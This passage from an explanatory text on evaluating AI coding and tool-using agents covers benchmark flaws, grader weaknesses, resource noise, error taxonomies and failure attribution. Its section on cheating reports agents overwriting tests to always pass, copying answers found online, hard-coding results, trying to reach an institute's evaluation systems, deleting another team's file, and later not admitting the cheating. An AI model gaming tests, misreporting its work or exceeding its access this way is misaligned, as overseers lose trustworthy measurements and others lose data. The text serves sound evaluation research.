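SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues described in the previous section, is named for a 2024 review in which three engineers checked each problem, but many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

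In one task, the agent must change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it reads type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. A correct solution that uses another name crashes the tests before they check its behaviour. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy, but the task description covers only one. Models often fix that issue and fail the tests for the other two. A labeller who saw only the trace and the verdict would probably call this incomplete work.

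An automatic solver doesn't catch either fault because the original programmer's fix passes both sets of tests, which were written for that fix. To find such faults, a reviewer has to ask whether a different but correct solution would also pass.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI deliberately audited hard ones. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, so flawed tests may well have accounted for many of the remaining failures. Flawed tests also affect research on how agents fail, since the search loops in the previous section came from failed runs on this benchmark, and some of those runs may have produced working code.

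Fixing such faults can leave rankings largely unchanged, as it did when Artificial Analysis upgraded its graders. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the agents' order (rank correlation 0.958).

### Graders that accept wrong work

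In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the user asks for something that the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response leaves the database as it was, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues point out that such an agent scores 38%, more than GPT-4o's 35.2%. A pass on these tasks therefore doesn't show that the agent read the policy, because it may have crashed before its first action.

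Other graders check too little. KernelBench, which tests programs written for graphics chips, fed them random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause, and the grader tried to detect it by searching the database log for the command SLEEP. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database didn't pause, which inflated the results by 32.5 points.

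Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find the worst of these faults, because any task it passes needs a better grader. Incomplete tests are harder to find, since incorrect work that passes them may look plausible. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

### Crashes and resource limits

An agent that writes and runs code can fail because its machine runs out of memory or time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits.

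| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended resources, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. A crash in the trace is therefore not enough to show that the test, rather than the agent, was at fault.

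Above three times the recommended resources, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use methods that would not run with less. On a task that involves statistical fitting, for example, some models start by installing many data science packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they write any code. Other models implement the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

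Whether to blame the agent or the limit in such a case depends on where the agent will work. If customers will run it on small machines, installing heavy packages is a real weakness. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and setting a higher limit at which the system stops the run. The gap between the two should absorb brief spikes without making the task noticeably easier. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this method to set resources for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

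A time limit can also make a harness look weaker than it is. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Giving each task a larger budget closed the gap, so Terminus 2 was slower but no less capable. A developer who saw only the first comparison might have rewritten prompts unnecessarily.

Kapoor and colleagues examined 1,634 traces from three benchmarks and found at least one environmental obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Agents can sometimes work around these obstacles, so obstacles may have caused a smaller share of the failures.

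A developer can test directly whether an obstacle caused the failure by removing it and running the task again, but a single rerun proves little. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. A task that passes after the repair might have passed on a second try anyway, so the developer should run it several times with the obstacle and several times without it.

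### Successes obtained by cheating

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file on the machine where the agent worked. Anyone could list or overwrite the file's contents without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then examined traces from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search for behaviour a person has described. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent had found the benchmark's answers online, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper. On the two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

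The search also exposed a harness fault in the official τ-bench code, which included an agent whose prompt used some of the benchmark's own tasks as worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results. They checked a sample of the traces that Docent flagged, which helps to estimate how many flags were false alarms but not how much cheating Docent missed.

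NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task with information that the evaluation's designers did not intend it to have. The agent may also have learned the answer in training, in which case it can solve the task without breaking any rule during the run. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions.

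Some agents cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan counts more than fooling a grader as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate false passes on another benchmark, but they do suggest that a developer using Gemini 3.8 Flash should check many more of its passes.

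Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In the UK AI Security Institute's study *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. One task was impossible because of a configuration error, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. If it had succeeded, it might have been recorded as passing the impossible task.

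*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes cheating easier to measure by planting shortcuts in the tasks. A program can then detect when an agent takes one, without a person or model having to judge the trace. But the program presumably misses any shortcut that nobody planted. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives benchmark designers a checklist based on eight types of flaw that recur in past incidents.

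### Fixable failures in safety tests

Faults in a test are a nuisance for someone trying to improve an agent, but in safety testing they can be dangerous. When evaluators test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, a model that fails for a trivial reason can look harmless.

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, distinguishes spurious failures from real ones in its guidance on capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the best it can do. Spurious failures are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit on the model's ability, while real failures have no obvious fix. Suppose a model plans an attack correctly but the harness cuts off its longest command. An attacker could repair the harness in an afternoon, so the evaluator should repair it and test again. If a model cannot find a weakness to attack even after reasonable changes to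 its prompt and tools, the failure is better evidence that it lacks the ability.

METR's distinction between spurious and real failures differs from the distinction between faults in the agent and faults in the test. An agent's developer would call the shortened command a fault of the agent, because the harness is part of the product, while METR would call it spurious, because METR is asking what the model could do in a better harness. The same trace can therefore need different labels depending on who will use it.

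Correcting such failures makes evaluators less likely to miss an ability that someone could easily bring out, but METR warns that finding and fixing them can take a lot of labour. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had access, partly because so many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Evaluators also risk helping too much, because if they correct every wrong turn, they may end up measuring their own skill instead of the agent's.

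Cheating can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, so AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results. AISI also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Auditing 100 runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 60. A labeller sorts the 40 failures by cause and finds that the most common is incomplete work, with 14. A reviewer then checks the failures against the task descriptions, the grader's code and the machine's logs, and finds that the test caused 10 of them. In eight, the agent did everything in the task description, but the grader required something more. In the ninth, a tool was out of service, and in the tenth, the machine ran out of memory.

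The reviewer next checks the 60 passes and finds that nine are false. In five, the agent's work was incomplete but the tests missed it, and in four, the agent had found the answer online.

| | Before any audit | After auditing failures | After auditing passes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete work | 14 | 6 | 11 |
| Wrong use of a tool | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Stopped too early | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Misread the request | 6 | 6 | 6 |
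| Cheated | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All agent failures | 40 | 30 | 39 |
| Score | 60 of 100 (60.0%) | 60 of 90 (66.7%) | 51 of 90 (56.7%) |

After the first audit, incomplete work drops from first place to joint last, so the developer would work on tool use instead. After the second, incomplete work and tool use are practically level again. Lenient tests tend to pass incomplete work, so auditing only the failures makes this problem look smaller than it is.

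Auditing only the failures also biases the score, because it can raise the score but never lower it. Here it raises the score from 60.0% to 66.7%, further from the 56.7% that the full audit gives. A developer who audits only the new version's failures and leaves the old version's score unchanged could see an improvement where there was none.

The developer can leave out the ten faulty tasks for now, but repairing them is better. If the grader was at fault, the developer can regrade the stored runs. If the repair changes the instructions, tools or memory limit, the agent has to run again because it faces different conditions. Terminal-Bench's version numbers follow this rule, so users can tell from them whether to rerun, regrade or reuse old results. When comparing two agents, the developer should drop a faulty task for both, even if one of them passed it, because a bad task can favour one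 model, as GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely passes show.

Let s be the reported score, f the share of failures that would have been passes on a sound test, and g the share of passes that are false. The corrected score is then

s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f

If the agent would pass all ten repaired tasks, f is 10/40 and g is 9/60, which gives 0.51 + 0.10 = 61%. The reported 60% was off by only one point, even though 19 of the 100 verdicts were wrong, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total. The list of causes would still include ten false failures and omit nine real ones.

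Few teams will check every pass, and a small random sample can miss many of the false ones. If six of the 60 passes are false and a reviewer reads 20 at random, the reviewer has an 8% chance of finding none of the six. It makes sense to add the most suspicious passes to the sample, such as those on tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, or on tasks whose tests require something missing from the description.

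## How error taxonomies are built and checked

The audit of 100 runs started from labels such as "incomplete work" and "stopped too early". An error taxonomy is a set of such labels with rules for assigning them. Each label names a failure mode, which is a recurring way runs go wrong. A taxonomy lets developers count failures instead of relying on the few they remember. But two people who understand "incomplete work" differently will get different counts from the same runs, and a label that covers two unrelated problems can lead the developer to make the wrong fix.

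AgentRx and MAST, two prominent taxonomies of agent errors, are based on a method from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. In this method, researchers read the material before they decide on any categories.

### From notes to categories

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 170 failed runs. Thirty-nine were shop tasks from τ-bench. Another 42 came from Flash, an agent system that investigates incidents in Microsoft's cloud services, and 44 came from Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and works with files. The other 45 came from published collections of failures by other agents.

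The work began with open coding. Three annotators read traces from the first three settings step by step and marked every point where the agent failed to make progress toward a correct outcome, even if it later recovered. For each one they recorded the step number, a short concrete description (the open code) and a reason. In one shop run, for example, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, which the tool's response contradicted. A useful open code for this would be "misreports the number of T-shirts" rather than "poor reasoning", which fits almost any failure.

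The annotators compared each new code with the existing ones, reused an existing one if it fitted, and periodically merged related codes into broader categories. The T-shirt error belongs under "misinterpretation of tool output", as does any other case where the tool worked but the agent misread the result.

Merging error categories takes the most judgement, and it is easy to merge too much. When Albayaydh and colleagues grouped over sixty error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, they put invented function names in the same cluster as wrong numbers of function calls, because both concern which tool to use. But an agent that invents a tool probably needs a different fix from one that calls a real tool too often. To check a merged category, a developer can ask whether the same fix could plausibly help with both errors.

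Researchers stop developing categories at saturation, when new traces no longer add new kinds of failure. Even then, some kinds may be missing. If 30 randomly chosen traces in a row contain nothing new, up to about 10% of future runs could still contain a new kind of failure (at 95% confidence). A taxonomy that is saturated in one setting may also be incomplete in another. Safety filters or access restrictions were the main cause of 9 of the 44 Magentic-One failures but of none of the 81 in τ-bench and Flash, so a team that had read only those 81 might never have created a category for this cause.

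The annotators also identified each run's critical failure step, the first error the agent did not recover from, and assigned it exactly one cause. They then froze the label definitions, relabelled the earlier traces and labelled the rest. Relabelling matters because definitions drift as annotators learn, so a label applied in the first week may have since changed meaning.

The 45 runs from other collections did not influence the categories, so they could be used to check whether the taxonomy transfers. In the published figures, 44 of them fall under one of the nine causes. But the list has no "other" category, so some of those runs may have been given a poorly fitting label.

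Annotating each run once took an average of 20 to 24 minutes, depending on the setting, or 62.5 hours for all 170 runs. Having two more people read 30 of them, as Barke and colleagues did to measure agreement, would add roughly 22 hours.

### The same causes in different settings

The finished taxonomy has nine causes. For each setting, the table shows the share of failed runs that had each cause at the critical step.

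| Cause | Meaning | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan not followed | The agent skips required steps or adds unplanned ones | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Invented information | It makes up, changes or omits facts without grounds | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Invalid tool call | Arguments are missing or malformed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
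| Misread tool output | It draws a wrong conclusion from a result | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Wrong plan for the request | It misunderstands the goal or constraints | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacks information needed at that point | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupported request | No tool can perform the action | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocks it | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
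| System failure | It cannot connect to a tool or service | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |

Under-specified user intent was the critical cause in 13 of the 39 τ-bench failures and in none of the 44 Magentic-One failures. If the 13 cases had been distributed at random among those 83 runs, the chance that all of them would be in τ-bench is about 1.5 in 100,000. A likely reason for the difference is that τ-bench's simulated customers reveal details during the conversation, while Magentic-One gets its question at the start. The agents also differ, so the environment may not explain the whole difference. A developer who set priorities from the τ-bench results would work on getting the agent to ask clarifying questions, which would have done little for Magentic-One.

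Misread tool output was common in every setting, so it is a reasonable first thing to check for in a new one. But the category is broad, covering anything from a miscounted list of T-shirts to a misunderstood server log, so the developer would still have to read the traces to find a fix.

The definition of a category can affect its size as much as the agent's behavior does. Barke and colleagues attributed a third of the failed shop runs to under-specified user intent, while Yao and colleagues had attributed only a tenth to the customer's instructions. But Yao and colleagues were looking for typos and ambiguity in the task, whereas Barke and colleagues' AgentRx category covers any run in which the agent lacked information it needed. That could include runs in which the agent should have asked for the information. If so, a developer who read "under-specified user intent" as the customer's fault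 would rewrite the tasks when the agent needed work.

### Fourteen yes-or-no questions

UC Berkeley researchers designed MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, for systems in which several agents work together. They read 150 traces closely to define 14 failure modes. The October 2025 version includes 1,642 labelled traces from seven agent frameworks, which would take people about 600 hours to read at AgentRx's pace.

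| Group | Failure mode | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Resets the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% |
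| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Verifies incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% |

A labeller answers 14 yes-or-no questions about each run, so one run can have several failure modes. The percentages, such as the 15.7% for repeated steps, are therefore shares of labels, not of runs.

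### Measuring agreement

If labellers disagree about what the categories mean, the counts are unreliable. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of decisions on which two labellers give the same answer, but this can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept using the labels at the same rates but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

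The language model that labels MAST traces matches human labels on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, and solving 0.77 = (0.94 − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) gives a pₑ of about 74%. Chance agreement is this high because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two labellers who usually answer "no" will agree on most decisions.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many failure modes the labeller misses and how many it marks wrongly. If the model and the human answer "yes" equally often, at a rate q, then pₑ = q² + (1 − q)², and a pₑ of 74% means that q is about 15%. A program that answered "no" to everything would therefore be about 85% accurate, with a kappa of 0. In 100 decisions, the human and the model each answer "yes" about 15 times and agree on about 12 of those. The model therefore misses about a fifth of the failure modes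 that a person marks, and about a fifth of its marks are false alarms. It is accurate enough for comparing common modes across hundreds of runs, but not for relying on a single label.

Barke and colleagues had three people independently label 30 runs, calculated kappa for each pair and reported a mean of 0.89. Chance agreement is much lower here than for MAST because the annotators had nine causes to choose from. If the 30 runs had the same mix of causes as the three settings they came from, chance agreement (pₑ) was about 18% and the annotators agreed on about 91% of runs. That is less raw agreement than MAST's labeller achieved, but a higher kappa.

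With a sample of only 30 runs, the margin of error on a kappa of 0.89 is about 0.12 for one pair of annotators. The runs also came from the three settings that had shaped the categories, so the result doesn't show that new annotators could apply the taxonomy equally well in other settings. Annotators can also agree and be wrong, because people who have spent weeks discussing the same traces may share a mistaken view of what caused a failure.

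Average kappa can also be high when one mode is badly defined. If kappa is low for "withholds information" and high for the rest, it makes sense to rewrite that definition or merge the mode with another, then measure again on traces that the annotators haven't discussed. Barke and colleagues turned each definition into a short list of yes-or-no questions to settle close cases. For example, they classify the cause as a wrong plan if the plan was wrong for the request, and as failing to follow the plan if the agent departed from a correct one.

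### Handing the labels to a model

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on individual modes, particularly rare ones. Suppose MAST's labeller had the same error rates on every mode, finding about 80% of true cases and wrongly flagging about 3.5% of runs without the mode. It would then report a mode present in 2% of runs as appearing in about 5%, and about two-thirds of those labels would be wrong. Common modes are less affected, so automatic counts tend to overstate how often rare problems occur.

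A labeller can also miss a whole category. The automatic version of AgentRx, in which a language model judges each run with the help of generated rules, identified the correct cause for 47% of τ-bench failures, 46% for Magentic-One, 59% for the other collections and 66% for Flash. Always guessing the most common cause would have scored 33% or 34% in each setting. In a breakdown of the τ-bench results, the judge never correctly identified under-specified user intent, the largest category there. A developer who relied on its counts would have missed the main cause of a third of the failures and overestimated other causes.

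Some of a labeller's apparent skill comes from the list of answers it receives. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave eight models 400 short invented traces to diagnose, first with a list of nine labels and then without one. A program, helped by another model where needed, translated each free-form diagnosis into one of the nine labels. Agreement with the intended labels was between 69% and 95% with the list and fell by 14.8 to 40.1 percentage points without it. The translation may account for part of the drop, and nobody has checked the translation against human judgement. Still, a model that can pick a plausible label from a list may be unable to work out what went wrong without one, and it may pick a plausible label even when none fits.

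Developers can guard against this by adding a "none of these" option and reading the runs that end up there, which also shows when a frozen taxonomy needs a new category. They can also hand-label a random sample, with extra runs for each rare category, and calculate the labelling model's misses and false alarms separately for each category. They need to repeat this check if they change the labelling model, because a new one can change the counts even when the agent hasn't changed.

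### One label or many

AgentRx assigns each run one cause, while MAST allows up to 14 failure modes per run. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels every error where it occurs in the trace. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging found 841 errors in 148 traces, nearly six per trace, and rated the impact of each as low, medium or high. Annotating each trace took 30 to 40 minutes.

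Labeling each run with only its critical failure gives the developer one fault to fix, and the shares of each cause add up to 100% of runs. However, Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, so counting only the critical ones leaves out 251. Some of these were harmless and some followed from the critical failure, but others may have been separate faults that would still make the run fail after the developer fixed the critical one.

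Labelling every error has the opposite problem, because trivial errors can dominate. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of TRAIL's 841 errors (42%), but about 44% of these had low impact. Service failures were rare and often harder to recover from. The share of ignored instructions also partly reflects the experiment's design, because Deshpande and colleagues added constraints such as output length limits to the coding agent's prompt to provoke errors. Annotators then marked an error when the agent printed too much.

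hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025) advises teams that are starting out to annotate only the first failure in each trace. *Aegis* (2025), which analysed 142 failed runs, labels the first unsuccessful subtask but skips errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome. This exception seems important because otherwise a mistyped command that the agent soon fixed could be labelled the cause of a failure fifty steps later. However, it requires the labeller to judge whether the agent really recovered.

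### Symptoms and causes

Some labels describe the visible symptom of a failure, such as running out of turns. *UniACE* (2026) has six categories, including exceeding the turn limit, and identifies such events mainly from error signals, so these labels take little effort to assign and are fairly objective. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups failures by whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, its actions or the control of its steps, which covers loops and premature stops. These labels can help a developer decide which component to inspect, but they don't establish the cause. An agent could run out of turns because of a bad plan, a broken tool or a limit that was too low.

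Labels for causes are more useful for choosing a repair, but harder to assign correctly. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent based its plan on the false assumption that a PDF had downloaded. A safety filter blocked the run at step 51, and the agent gave an unsupported answer. The annotators attributed the failure to invented information. The automatic judge attributed it to the safety filter, but relaxing the filter would not have produced the missing PDF.

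Labeling cause and consequence separately avoids having to choose between them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri record the kind of mistake, such as a wrong argument, and its impact, such as a privacy leak, an unnecessary cost or no harm. A wrong customer number could lead to any of these three impacts, and a developer would probably want to fix the privacy leak first even if it happened least often. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly separates types of fault, symptoms and root causes.

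*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) uses four labels: who or what was responsible, the type of failure, the stage of the work and the ability involved. Each extra label can narrow down the repair but leaves fewer failures in each combination of labels. With four options per label, there would be 256 combinations, so 100 failed runs would leave most of them empty.

### General and specific categories

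A general taxonomy lets researchers compare agents that do different work. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) uses only three broad categories to cover around 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks: failures of action or planning, failures to monitor progress, and failures to evaluate the outcome. It links each type of failure to skills such as tracking state, correcting mistakes and following policy, and finds that some patterns recur across benchmarks and models.

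Such results are most useful to people who train models and can create training tasks for a missing skill. But evaluators can only infer that a skill is missing from the agent's behaviour. An agent that never asks a question may lack initiative, or it may be following an instruction in its prompt not to bother the customer. A team that uses another company's model would learn more from narrower labels. TRAIL, for example, has separate categories for rate limits, failed logins and missing resources, each of which points to a particular setting or service.

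An error taxonomy can suit one product and still allow comparison between agents if it divides a few general causes into local ones. The developer of a shop's agent might split "misread tool output" into misread prices, stock levels and order histories, and still compare the total with another agent's. The general causes can stay fixed while the local ones change with the product.

### Taxonomies that don't translate

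Studies are often hard to compare because their taxonomies' labels don't match. Barke and colleagues found no equivalent in MAST for invalid tool calls, unsupported requests, guardrails or system failures. Their automatic judge gave one of these four labels to 7.6% of 1,022 MAST traces, but it makes enough errors that this figure is only a rough estimate.

Taxonomies can also differ in content despite matching names. Mazaheri and Mazaheri say their AgentAtlas trace taxonomy adopts AgentRx's nine categories with minor changes in wording, but the two lists differ considerably. Theirs includes looping, contaminated memory and misplaced trust in outside content, which AgentRx's does not. It lacks categories for under-specified intent, unsupported requests, guardrails and system failures, the four causes that most often lie outside the agent. If a server outage caused a failure, a labeller using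 the AgentAtlas list would have to blame the agent or leave the run unlabelled.

Some failure modes in one taxonomy have no clear counterpart in another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different parties and keep their information private. One of its failure modes, in which an agent never discovers that another could have helped, has no counterpart in MAST. Conversely, MAST's modes for lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps assume that the agents share one process. The mapping between the two taxonomies is approximate, and several modes in one sometimes correspond to a single mode in the other.

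Albayaydh and colleagues treat overlap between independent taxonomies as evidence that their six clusters are sound. They write that MAST's three groups map closely onto their clusters for agent coordination and benchmark validity. The match looks doubtful for MAST's verification group, because an agent failing to check its own work is a different problem from a benchmark failing to measure that work. Different people also have to fix these problems, the agent's developer for the checking and the benchmark's maintainer for the test.

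Until taxonomies share definitions, the safest way to compare two sets of runs is to relabel both with the same taxonomy. Adding up published percentages from studies that count different things can produce a figure that looks precise but has no clear meaning.

### Labelling the successes

Most of these taxonomies were built from failures, but a failure mode, like the search loops in coding runs, may also be common in runs that succeed. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared failed and successful runs on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations work. The study applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that looks for the causes of service outages, 100 using Gemini 3 Flash and 105 each using Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

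Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini, 4.7 with Kimi and 5.3 with GPT-OSS. Sebin and colleagues attribute the higher numbers to errors that cascade from an early mistake. They may be right, but the count doesn't show which failure came first, and it would also be higher if the weaker models made more unrelated mistakes.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports how often errors appeared in successful and failed runs. For Gemini, incorrect verification (accepting a wrong result after checking it) appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, while repeated steps appeared in 59% of failed runs and 71% of successful ones. A developer who had labelled only the failed runs might have given both errors the same priority, because they were about equally common there.

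To see what this means for a single run, suppose that 75 of the 100 Gemini runs succeeded, based on the model's average recall (the share of true causes it found) of 75.5%.

| Failure mode | In failed runs | In successful runs | Failure rate with the mode | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | 66% | 14% | 61% | 12% |
| Repeated steps | 59% | 71% | 22% | 32% |

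Checking the same measurement twice is often good practice during an outage, so it makes sense that repetition is common in successful runs. Sebin and colleagues suggest that Gemini sometimes fails because it doesn't repeat enough. But with only about 25 failed runs, a 12-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 52-point gap for incorrect verification is much too large to be due to chance, and incorrect verification is also more common in the other models' failed runs than in their successful ones (83% against 43% for Kimi, and 94% against 50% for GPT-OSS).

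Even so, the gap does not prove that incorrect verification causes the failures. Part of it follows from the definition, because an agent can only approve a wrong result if it has produced one, and failed runs contain more wrong results. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap, as with search loops. A labeller who knows that a run failed may judge its checks more harshly, so it helps to hide the outcome where possible.

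The poor check may also come after the mistake that caused the failure. Jha and colleagues found that the agents often failed to fetch the evidence they needed, but seldom ignored evidence they had. An agent that hasn't seen the relevant log may check a wrong diagnosis against everything it knows and still approve it. Requiring stronger proof before the agent finishes, as Sebin and colleagues recommend, might make it keep looking, or might only make it give no answer instead of a wrong one. The developer would have to make the change and run the agent again to find out.

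Jha and colleagues also report overall shares for all 14 modes, which they say come from their own traces. However, these shares match those in MAST's original data and don't fit the ITBench runs. Incorrect verification is 9.1% of labels in MAST's data. In GPT-OSS's failed runs it must be about 18%, since it appears in 94% of them and they average 5.3 modes each. They still use the totals for MAST's system-design and verification groups to argue that their redesigned agent eliminates over two-thirds of the observed failures.

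Sebin and colleagues divide the modes into fatal ones, which a developer should fix, and recoverable ones, which matter less. But they first call incorrect verification the most prominent fatal flaw and later list it as recoverable, explaining that the agent does at least verify, if poorly. Actions that contradict the agent's reasoning also appear on both lists. The lists are meant to set priorities, but a developer following the first would start with verification, while one following the second might leave it alone and work instead on when the agent stops.

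Both descriptions are partly true. Incorrect verification is much more common in failed runs, but it also appears in some successful ones, including half of GPT-OSS's. There were probably only about a dozen of those GPT-OSS successes, so the true share could be far from half. "Fatal" and "recoverable" are also labels and need definitions fixed in advance, such as a minimum difference in failure rates between runs with and without the failure mode. It would be simpler to publish both failure rates, separately for each model because one model may usually recover from a mistake that another rarely does.

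## Locating the step where a run went wrong

A developer who knows that incorrect verification is common in failed runs still has to find the mistake in each run that came first and caused the rest. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the step responsible for a failed run and, in a team of agents, the agent that took it. Most methods try to do this using only the trace, without rerunning the agent.

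Finding the step where a run went wrong is hard because the visible error often appears long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose an agent has to calculate a retail chain's revenue per store in 2025.

1. It finds the chain's annual report.
2. It reads the number of stores from the 2024 column (412) instead of the 2025 column (438).
3. It reads the 2025 revenue, €876 million.
4. It divides the two and gets €2.13 million per store.
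5. It finds a press release that gives €2.0 million.
6. It suspects its arithmetic, repeats the division and gets €2.13 million again.
7. It answers €2.13 million.

The mistake is at step 2, which looks like any other successful lookup unless someone compares it with the table. The trouble becomes noticeable at step 5, and the wrong answer appears at step 7.

In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call it downstream contamination when later steps build on bad information from an earlier mistake and produce failed tool calls and retries that look worse than the mistake itself. In one set of web and file tasks, the average run has 52 turns, but human annotators placed the responsible error at about step 15. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists finding root causes in long runs as an open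 problem.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Write Z(τ) = 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step t. For a failed run, the decisive error is then at step

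t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

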